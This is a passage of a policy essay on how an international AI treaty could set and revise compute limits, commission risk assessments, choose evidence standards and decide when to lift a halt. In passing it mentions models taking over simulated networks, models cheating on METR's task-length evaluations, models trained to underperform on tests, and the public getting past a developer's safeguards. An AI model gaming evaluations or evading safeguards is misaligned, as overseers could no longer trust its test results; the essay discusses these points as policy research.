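Combining the experts' estimates turns a disagreement about the risk into a disagreement about how to combine them. If five experts say 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3% and 10%, the median is 0.2% and the treaty body keeps the limit. The mean is 2.1%, which would lead the body to tighten the limit. Almost all of that mean comes from one expert, and either she or the other four may have misunderstood the problem.

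The cost also depends on how far the limit falls. A cut to 10^24 might affect a few dozen companies, while a cut to 4 × 10^21 would affect university laboratories and require inspectors to watch much smaller clusters. If the deeper cut cost 20, it would be better than no cut only if p were above 10%, the top of the experts' range.

The treaty body can also use expected loss to work out how much better evidence is worth. Suppose it thinks 0.1% and 10% are equally likely to be the right value of p. If it acted now, it would tighten the limit, at a cost of 1. If a study first established the right value, the body would keep the limit if p was 0.1%, with an expected loss of 0.2, and tighten it if p was 10%, at a cost of 1. The average is 0.6, so the study is worth up to 0.4, provided that the harm can't happen before the results arrive.

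Measuring g, the rate of efficiency progress, more accurately is a good candidate for such a study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI research by AI systems could keep accelerating without more chips or human researchers. Research keeps accelerating in 49% of the simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning g would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. The model leaves out shortages of computation for training and experiments, so its ranking of the inputs is more useful than the 49% figure.

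### Minimizing regret

Minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, needs no probabilities. Regret is the difference between what a decision costs and what the best decision would have cost, given what actually happened. The treaty body works out the largest regret that each option could bring and picks the option for which it is smallest. With the same values as before:

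| Option | Regret if the harm is real | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten the limit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the limit | 199 | 0 | 199 |

If the harm is real, tightening the limit leads to a loss of 1, while keeping it leads to a loss of 200, which is 199 more. If the harm is not real, tightening leads to an unnecessary loss of 1. Tightening is therefore the better choice under the rule, and the experts no longer have to agree on p.

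But the rule would give the same answer for an invented harm. Suppose a delegate claims that training runs above 10^24 FLOP cause earthquakes, and puts the loss at 200. The table is identical, so the rule still says the treaty body should tighten the limit. With these two options, the rule favours tightening whenever L is more than twice C, however implausible the harm.

Opponents of a tighter limit can also invent a large number, and the decision then goes to the side whose number is larger. If another delegate claims that tightening would block a medical discovery worth 500, the largest regret from tightening rises to 501 and the rule favours keeping the current limit.

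Minimax regret therefore needs a plausibility test to decide which outcomes belong in the table. The treaty body could ask for a chain of steps from the training run to the harm, and for each step, some evidence that anyone can test. A claim that more capable models could break into hospital networks would pass, because evaluators have already watched models take over simulated networks. The earthquake claim would fail at the first step. The test shouldn't require that the whole harm has happened before, since that would exclude every new kind of disaster. Any such test brings back some judgment about probability, but experts may agree more easily that a harm is plausible than on whether its probability is 0.1% or 10%.

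### Choosing a rule that does tolerably

Robust decision-making also avoids relying on a single set of probabilities, but it does so by comparing policies across many possible futures. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation set out the method in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). Analysts simulate a candidate policy in hundreds or thousands of futures and look for the conditions shared by the futures in which it fails. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. The whaling commission's scientists tested their catch rule in a similar way.

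RAND researchers applied the method to a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan tended to do badly if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change reduced imported water more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground. Without having to decide how likely this combination was, the agency could watch for the warning signs and be ready to expand measures such as water recycling.

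The same approach shows how hard it is to choose a single compute limit two years ahead. The table gives the computation each limit would allow, adjusted for efficiency, as a multiple of what the original limit allowed. A value of 1 means that capability has stayed constant, and a value of 4 means that developers can do what would once have taken four times the original limit.

| Limit after two years | True g = 1 | True g = 3 | True g = 6 | True g = 50 |
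|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 1 | 9 | 36 | 2,500 |
| 1.1 × 10^24 | 0.11 | 1 | 4 | 278 |
| 2.8 × 10^23 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1 | 69 |
| 4 × 10^21 | 0.0004 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 1 |

None of these limits is acceptable in every column. The best compromise for the full range is 2 × 10^23, which would still be 50 times too strict if g were 1 and 50 times too loose if g were 50.

Shortening the interval between revisions reduces the error much more than choosing a better limit. Over six months, a yearly gain of 50 is a factor of only about 7. A treaty body that lowered the limit to 3.8 × 10^24 for the first half-year would be wrong by at most a factor of 2.7 in either direction. It could then correct the error before setting the next limit.

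This works only if the treaty body can find out at each review how far capability has moved. One way would be to train a model at the current limit with the best methods available and give it the same tests as six months earlier. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* favours using evaluations like this to calibrate a compute threshold, although they can't cover every danger. If inspectors tested a typical model, they could badly underestimate what the best one could do. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for differences between developers and release dates, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th.

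### Deciding in advance what would change the limit

Adaptive planning adds commitments about future changes. Warren Walker and other policy analysts distinguish signposts, which officials monitor, from triggers, the signpost values at which officials act. London's flood plan for the Thames works in roughly this way. Officials track sea level and other indicators, and can bring forward or postpone major works depending on how quickly the indicators change.

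A treaty body could monitor the speed of AI progress as a signpost. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues includes a method for detecting when progress has doubled in speed. In simulations with moderate noise, the method usually detected the change within two or three months, but it also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. If progress accelerated in 10 of 100 periods and the method detected all ten, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

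That is good enough to trigger an early review but not to lower the limit automatically. Ho and colleagues ran the method on real data and found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024. An alarm set at exactly 2 would have missed this, so the threshold also needs some thought.

Dated forecasts are another way to settle in advance what would count as evidence. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 someone would match it with only 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the commenter who had criticised his method predicted 3 × 10^23. They had argued at length about whether the method was reliable, but their forecasts differed by a factor of only 1.6. Delegates with forecasts this close could probably agree on a limit. They would also need to agree to keep the test fixed, since Scher expected the benchmarks in the index to change.

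An adaptive plan depends on getting a warning before the harm occurs. Barnett thinks it may be impossible to know when governments are about to lose the ability to restrain AI, and so recommends acting conservatively now. Scher and colleagues similarly defend low thresholds because nobody knows how much training would be dangerous and a limit set too high could cause enormous harm. Governments can later raise a limit that proves too strict, but they may never be able to verify that a rival has deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

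This is a good reason to start somewhat below the compromise figure, perhaps at 10^24 instead of 3.8 × 10^24, but a weaker reason to start at 4 × 10^21. A limit that low would stop a lot of harmless research and require far more intrusive inspections, which could drive away countries the treaty needs.

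## Commissioning assessments and choosing evidence standards for an AI treaty

If a treaty body revised a compute limit every few months, it would need a quick way to commission assessments and a rule for what the assessors must find. The other regimes offer partial models for both.

| Regime | Who can ask for an assessment | Who carries it out | Finding required before a change | Who decides | How a state can escape | Time from proposal to effect |
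|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Nobody needs to, since one is due at least every four years | Three expert panels | None | The parties, if necessary by two thirds | By leaving | About a year |
| Stockholm Convention | Any party | 31 specialists whom governments nominate | Harm is "likely" and warrants global action | The parties, if necessary by three quarters | By refusing in writing or registering an exemption | Over five years for chlorpyrifos |
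| Rotterdam Convention | Two countries from different regions that have restricted the chemical | An expert committee | National notifications meet written criteria | The parties, by consensus | By blocking the listing for everyone | Ten years or more for some chemicals, after the parties accepted the finding |
| WTO food and farming rules | The government making the rule | That government, or a body it relies on | A risk assessment that reasonably supports the rule | That government, subject to review by a panel | By adopting a provisional measure | None, since review comes afterwards |
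| 1961 drug convention | A government or WHO | WHO's expert committee | Abuse and ill effects like those of listed drugs | 53 governments, by simple majority | No opt-out, only a request for review | Six months to two years after WHO's advice |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any member | The Director-General's staff | The change is technical | The Council if nobody objects, otherwise the Conference | By leaving | 20 months for the first change |
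| Whaling moratorium | The members promised a review by 1990 | The Scientific Committee | None that obliges members to lift it | The members, by three quarters | By objecting within 90 days or leaving | Still in force 36 years after the deadline |
| IPCC special report | The climate conference | Scientists whom the IPCC selects | None | The climate conference, by consensus | No duty to act | Nearly three years for the report alone |
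| EU compute threshold | The Commission | The Commission, after consulting national experts | The change is needed to reflect the state of the art | The Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects | No opt-out | No change so far |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The technical staff | The technical staff | None | The United States and China, each with a veto | By leaving | Immediate in an emergency, but only for 30 days |

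Scientists advise and governments decide in almost all of these regimes. The small exception is subsistence whaling, where favourable scientific advice can renew a catch limit. The regimes differ more in whether they specify what scientists should look for, as the Stockholm Convention and the drug convention do. The Montreal Protocol has worked well without such instructions because its parties mostly wanted the same thing.

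Listings under the Rotterdam Convention are slow because any one party can block them. The convention requires less of its experts than the Stockholm Convention does, yet some chemicals have waited far longer for a Rotterdam listing than chlorpyrifos did for a Stockholm one. A demanding evidence standard is therefore not the main cause of delay.

### A commission in 120 days

No published draft of an AI treaty has a full procedure for commissioning an assessment. The timetable below is inferred from the other regimes, except where a published proposal is cited.

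| Days | Step | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A member state, the technical staff or an expert panel files a request with reasons | Inference from the EU's expert alerts |
| 1–10 | The council of member states settles the question | Inference from the IPCC's report on 1.5°C |
| 11–20 | The secretariat picks assessors from a standing list and publishes their interests | Inference |
| 21–70 | Two teams test the model separately at the developer's site | On-site access from Scher and colleagues, the second team an inference |
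| 71–90 | The developer and governments correct factual errors, and the assessors publish their report with any dissents | Inference |
| 91–120 | The council decides | Inference |

An AI treaty would probably need scheduled reviews and a way to order an assessment between them. Suspicion should be enough to start an assessment, since requesting one does not itself change any limit. Companies could supply some of the warnings that prompt these requests. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its 166 expert participants wanted companies to disclose publicly when they exceed a threshold. The results may be slightly biased towards thresholds because the survey did not ask whether thresholds were appropriate.

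The trigger also has to come early enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one developer's promise to halt development, because it applies only after a model passes a critical capability level. By then the dangerous model exists, and somebody could steal it.

An assessment that must be finished in fifty days needs a narrow question, such as whether the best model that anyone can train with 10^24 operations could take over a certain kind of network, and how the answer would change at 3 × 10^23. "Is frontier AI safe?" is too broad. The council could also write down beforehand what it would do if the model succeeded in none, three or eight of ten runs. If its members can't agree on a question by day 10, the wording in the original request should stand, so that a government can't stop an assessment by haggling over the wording.

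**The assessors.** The UN's committee on atomic radiation, made up of experts from 31 states, has assessed radiation doses and health effects since 1955 and leaves safety standards to other bodies. The United Nations University credits this separation with protecting the committee's credibility. But much of the expertise on radiation is in universities and public laboratories, while companies employ most of the people who have trained a frontier AI model.

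Developers say they can test their models better because they know them well. They may be right, but they have an interest in the result. The experts in the survey by Schuett and colleagues thought companies might underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. A reasonable compromise would let company staff explain their systems and correct mistakes, but not write the findings. Assessors should own no shares in the developer or its competitors, since an engineer with shares in a competitor could gain from a harsh report.

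Such a rule could leave too few qualified people. If 14 of 20 qualified candidates own shares in an AI company, only six remain, which is not enough for two teams of five. The treaty body would have to pay well enough for some of the 14 to sell their shares and leave the industry for a few years.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a system in which accredited private auditors would run the many routine tests that need only ordinary user access. Public auditors with security clearance would handle the most serious risks, which may require access to a model's internal workings.

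**Access and secrecy.** *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international agency, loosely based on the UN's nuclear inspectorate, whose auditors could eventually run tests inside data centres. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, staff can obtain copies of a model as it develops, but inspectors may not remove storage devices from the training site. The staff can refuse to let a training run start if the developer gives too little access to its data.

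That penalty could extend to assessments of finished models, though the draft does not propose this. If a developer withheld a test result, the assessors could presume that it was unfavourable. The EC lost its case on one beef hormone partly because the other side kept its safety data confidential, and such a presumption would have counted that secrecy against whoever held the data. The presumption would also give governments a reason to file requests just to learn a foreign company's secrets, so assessors should report results and methods to the council without handing over the model.

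**Replication.** A second team can check whether a successful attack depended on something odd in the first team's setup. But the two teams' results may differ by chance. Suppose one team sees three successes in ten runs and the other sees none in ten. If the model's real success rate was the same for both, all three successes would fall to one team about 21% of the time. The teams should therefore agree beforehand to do more runs if their results differ.

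Giving both teams access to the same model is harder. Scholefield and colleagues note that national institutes may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own country, and would then have to recognise one another's results. China might reasonably refuse to rely on an American test of an American model. Letting a foreign team test the model on site would be slower and more awkward than mutual recognition, but it would give that team's government better grounds for trusting the result.

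Assessors who disagree should give their own probabilities and say what result would change their minds. For example, an assessment might report that seven assessors put the risk below 1%, while two put it near 20% because they think the test network was easier to defend than real ones. This gives the council much more information than "most assessors think the risk is low", and it lets the council see that the next test should use a network as hard to defend as real ones.

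Governments may still reject a completed assessment. More than 400 experts worked on an international assessment of agricultural science between 2005 and 2008, and its reports criticised industrial farming. The United States, Canada and Australia rejected the final assessment, according to the United Nations University.

### Why four months matters

METR's time horizon is the length of software task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. It doubles every four to seven months, according to the research that the UN's AI panel cites. The table shows how much it would grow at that rate while a treaty body waited.

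| Wait | Growth if it doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years, the longest gap between Montreal assessments | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |
| 20 months, the first change to the chemical weapons lists | 32-fold | 7-fold |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 120 days | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |

At the faster rate, the length of task that models can do would double twelve times in a four-year cycle. If a model could do a one-hour task at the start, its successors could do a 4,096-hour task by the end, which is about two years of full-time work. At the slower rate, they could do a task that takes about three weeks of full-time work. A four-year cycle looks too slow at either rate.

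The current level of capability is uncertain, as well as its rate of growth. METR's estimates of the length of tasks GPT-5.6 Sol can complete differed by a factor of more than twenty, depending on how METR counted cheating. If that length doubles every four months, a factor of twenty equals about 17 months of progress. The measure also covers mainly software tasks, and doubling the length of those tasks doesn't mean twice as much danger. Rapid growth in task length is a reason to assess the risks sooner, but it can't replace that assessment.

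Even at the faster rate, only one doubling occurs in 120 days. Cutting the procedure to 60 days would reduce that to half a doubling but leave little time for testing or for a second team. Governments could instead act provisionally while the assessors work.

### One finding, five standards

Suppose a model trained within the treaty's limit takes control of a realistic copy of a water company's network in three of ten runs. The council has to decide whether this is enough evidence to lower the limit for everybody.

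Published work has proposed numerical thresholds and safety cases for AI. Applying the other three standards to an AI treaty is an inference from trade law, the chemicals treaties and decision theory.

**Numerical screening.** The treaty could require action whenever a model succeeds in at least a quarter of ten runs, which means three or more. By chance, a model whose real success rate is 30% would fall below this standard 38% of the time, and one whose real rate is only 10% would meet it 7% of the time.

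More runs would reduce these errors, but developers could also train a model to do badly on the particular test. This objection is serious if the number alone determines whether a risk is acceptable, but weaker if it only determines which models get a full assessment, as the Stockholm criteria do for chemicals. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, experts widely agreed that training compute should not be used by itself to judge a risk unacceptable, which supports limiting numbers in this way, at least for compute. *AI risk thresholds*, a set of proposals by the European think tank CFG for the 2025 Paris summit, recommends starting with interim thresholds based on expert consensus and turning them into numbers as the data improve.

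**Likely harm that warrants global action.** The council would now need to know what happens outside the test. Suppose assessors give an 80% chance that a criminal group gets the model, an 80% chance that it then attacks a water company, and a 70% chance that the attack causes serious harm. Each step is likely, but the chance that all three happen is only 45%. The IPCC defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66%, so the harm wouldn't count as likely and the limit would stay where it is.

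A standard like this would allow a 10% chance of a disaster that killed millions. Its defenders could lower the required probability as the harm gets worse, for example to 50% for a regional water shortage and 1% for mass deaths. That would fix the worst fault, but the council would then have to agree on a scale of harms. The standard's advantage over a bare test score is that somebody has to explain how the damage would happen.

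Under the standard of **a respectable scientific basis**, WTO judges accept a minority view if it comes from qualified people and the reasoning from the evidence to the rule is coherent. The water company finding would easily meet this standard if a competent team had written it up, even if most of their colleagues thought the test unrealistic.

A proposal to change the limit might pass too easily, because respectable AI researchers hold almost every view of the risk. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task. The other 62% also included many respectable researchers. Governments could therefore find qualified sources both for tightening the limit and for abolishing it.

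This standard suits a government defending its own rule, since other governments can keep theirs. It is a poor basis for a permanent limit that binds everyone, but would make more sense for a temporary measure that expires unless better evidence arrives.

**Expected loss.** With the invented values used earlier, the council should lower the limit if the probability of the harm is above 0.5%.

The three successes raise the probability that the danger is real, but delegates who started with different estimates can read this evidence correctly and still disagree about the lower limit. Suppose such a result is five times as likely if the danger is real as it is otherwise. A delegate who started at 0.2% should move to about 1% and vote for the lower limit, while one who started at 0.01% should move to about 0.05% and vote against it.

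Most of these numbers are guesses, but delegates who vote without writing down any numbers are guessing too. If each delegate published a starting probability and an estimate of the loss, the others could at least see whether they disagreed about the test, the danger or the loss. It would still be unwise to adopt the formula's result automatically, because delegates can invent losses.

**Proof of safety by the developer.** The last standard shifts the burden of proof to the developer. Scholefield and colleagues quote a definition of a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, in which a developer identifies hazards, analyses how they could cause harm and evaluates its safeguards. The aim is to show that the risk stays below the regulator's maximum.

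In the simplest safety case, the developer argues that its model can't do the dangerous thing. A model that succeeds in three of ten runs can do it, so the developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards keep criminals from using the ability. If the developer failed to persuade the assessors, the council would lower the limit.

A developer should not meet the evidence standard merely by having a plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises a halt clause that requires the developer to specify safeguards for a critical model, but not to show that they are sufficient.

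### Can anyone prove a negative?

In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Shapira, MIT professor Tegmark and former White House adviser Ball discuss who should have to prove what about AI safety. Tegmark wants AI companies, like drug companies, to quantify a product's harms and benefits and persuade independent experts that it is safe enough. The regulator would set the target, and the company could choose how to meet it.

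Ball replied that regulators usually check positive claims rather than ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation officials, for example, check whether a plane's turbine blades have the right chemistry, but don't require proof that the plane will never crash. He doubts that anyone could write such claims for a system as general as an advanced AI model. He also expects other demands to be added, such as proof that a model will not eliminate anyone's job, which established businesses could use to block competition.

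Tegmark claimed, as an example, that thalidomide had maimed more than a hundred thousand American babies. The real number was tiny because an official at the Food and Drug Administration was not satisfied with the safety evidence and refused to approve the drug, which supports his argument better than the figure he gave.

Ball is right that strict proof is unattainable. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, testers need to see it fail 299 times in a row. For a rate below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 consecutive failures, and even then the result applies only to that test. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes a developer that paid testers to get harmful answers out of its system. In about 3,000 hours, no tester got past the safeguards on all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several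 people did so within five days.

Tegmark asked for a risk below a stated level, which is a lower bar than proof. Aviation regulators accept evidence that a risk is below such a level because engineers understand why turbine blades crack. Nobody understands a frontier model that well, so a safety case for one would rest mostly on tests and safeguards. I think developers should still bear the burden of proof for the largest training runs, since they have the best information and the most money to investigate the risks. For small runs, that burden would mostly protect big companies from competition from university laboratories.

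### Should loosening be harder than tightening?

A treaty body doesn't have to choose one standard for every decision. It could, for instance, use these three, none of which appears in the published drafts:

- An emergency cut needs one credible test result and a plausible route to severe harm. It lapses after 120 days unless the council confirms it.
- An ordinary cut needs a result that a second team has reproduced, and a finding that the expected harm exceeds the cost.
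- A higher limit needs a safety case that independent assessors have accepted.

The main reason to make loosening harder is that the council can reverse an unnecessary cut but cannot recover copies of a dangerous model once they have spread.

The emergency cut has to stay in force until the assessment is finished. Under the 30-day rule that Scher and colleagues propose, a cut would lapse before the assessors in the timetable above had finished their second week of testing, so a government that opposed the cut would only have to wait for it to expire.

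The argument against making cuts easier than increases is that it pushes the limit down whatever the evidence. If one false alarm a year halved the limit and the council reversed only half of these cuts, the limit would be 1/32 of its correct level after ten years. Delay also causes irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients waiting for a drug that a permitted model would have helped to find. Governments that foresaw these problems might not join the treaty.

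Different standards also give people something to manipulate. Finke expects companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxation, whatever its purpose. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an AI incident.

On balance the asymmetry seems justified, provided that temporary cuts do expire and that the treaty judges whether a change tightens or loosens the rule by what it allows developers to build. If training becomes three times more efficient in a year, cutting the limit to a third leaves developers able to build what they could build before, so the cut should not have to meet the evidence standard for tightening. Leaving the limit unchanged would loosen the rule without anyone having shown that this was safe.

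### Conditions for lifting a halt

A halt raises the same problem on a larger scale. Finke reviewed major arms control and environmental treaties, including those on nuclear proliferation, biological weapons and the ozone layer, and found none that specified when its restrictions would have achieved their purpose. Their provisions for ending obligations mostly cover states that want to leave early.

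Finke rates possible conditions mainly by how well they track the real risk, but also by how easily others can verify them and how much freedom they leave to states.

| Condition | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed end date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it expires |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Safety under a halt says little about safety without one |
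| A single global AI project | Medium | High | One powerful state can keep the halt going by refusing to join |
| Progress in safety research and social preparation | High | Medium | Experts don't agree on what would be enough |

The most accurate condition for ending the agreement is also the hardest to write. Finke considers having a council of experts estimate the probability of catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement, and ending the agreement if the two estimates are close. (His sentence reverses the comparison, so as written the agreement would end when it reduced the risk most.) Governments might reject the council's estimates because they cared more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or because they were more or less cautious than the experts.

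He also suggests a list of narrower problems, like the unsolved problems for which mathematicians offer prizes. One might be to explain all of a capable model's outputs in terms people can understand. Researchers could tell more easily whether somebody had solved such a problem, but solving it might not make AI safe.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the decision. The limit would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Any state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

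Finke's approach is more practical than asking negotiators to solve the problem at the start, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep the halt, because the halt expires if the parties disagree. The whaling moratorium, by contrast, continues unless the parties agree to lift it, and it has lasted for decades past its review date. Scher and colleagues, who think a halt might have to last for decades, would presumably find Finke's default much too risky.

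The right length for a pause depends on how fast safety research reduces risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause that must keep risk at or below a ceiling and end before the developer loses its lead. A starting hazard of w falls to w × e^(−mv) after time v, where m is the rate at which research adds protection. The pause must begin before the hazard exceeds the ceiling.

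In a simplified example, resuming work today would put the hazard at four times the ceiling. The pause must last two years if research halves the hazard every year, and four years if halving takes two. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months, so the United States would lose its lead during either pause unless China paused too. This supports a treaty, but its members would have to measure m, and nobody has a good way to do that yet.

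### "Broad scientific consensus"

On 22 October 2025 an American campaign group published a one-sentence statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental work. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay in place until there is broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably", as well as strong public support. By the time of a later Future of Life Institute newsletter, almost 65,000 people had signed the statement, including eight Nobel laureates.

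The statement does not name anyone to certify the consensus. The UN's AI panel is an obvious candidate, but it has not published a definition of consensus, even for its own reports. A treaty could set up a special panel and require, say, 90% of its members to agree. With 30 members, any four could keep the ban in place by disagreeing, so governments would fight over the appointments. A survey of thousands of researchers would be harder to fill with allies, but many of them would know little about safety, and those who worked for AI companies would have a stake in the answer.

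The panel would also need to know what level of risk it was agreeing on. Ninety per cent of experts might agree that the risk of catastrophe was below 10% while only a third thought it was below 0.1%. Those who agreed that it was below 10% could still all believe that development was too dangerous.

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Ball objected that the ban would make its own condition impossible to meet, because researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Ball added that if governments made an exception for one approved group, that group would have a monopoly on a very powerful technology. A reader of thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever met such conditions.

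Genetically modified food is a fairly close parallel on the science. The United Nations University describes how decades of studies led health bodies to agree that approved products were no riskier than conventional crops, while the public argument moved to ethics and economics. This shows that scientists can agree on the safety of something controversial, but they took decades to do so, with the products already on sale. A ban on superintelligence would rule out that kind of evidence.

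The blogger thezvi, who signed the statement, reads it less literally. He doesn't think anyone can prove that a superintelligence is safe, and wants developers to reduce the risk to an acceptable level and make a strong case that they have done so. That standard could be met, perhaps through research on smaller systems and a series of cautious increases in the limit. The literal condition probably couldn't be, because a few informed sceptics will remain whatever the evidence.

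A treaty would have to choose between these readings of "broad scientific consensus". The drafters could replace the phrase with a stated level of risk, a panel that governments appoint before they know what it will conclude, and the share of its members who must agree. They should keep public support as a separate condition, tested for example by a vote in each parliament. Governments that oppose superintelligence on other grounds could then say so, and would not need to keep asking scientists for more studies.
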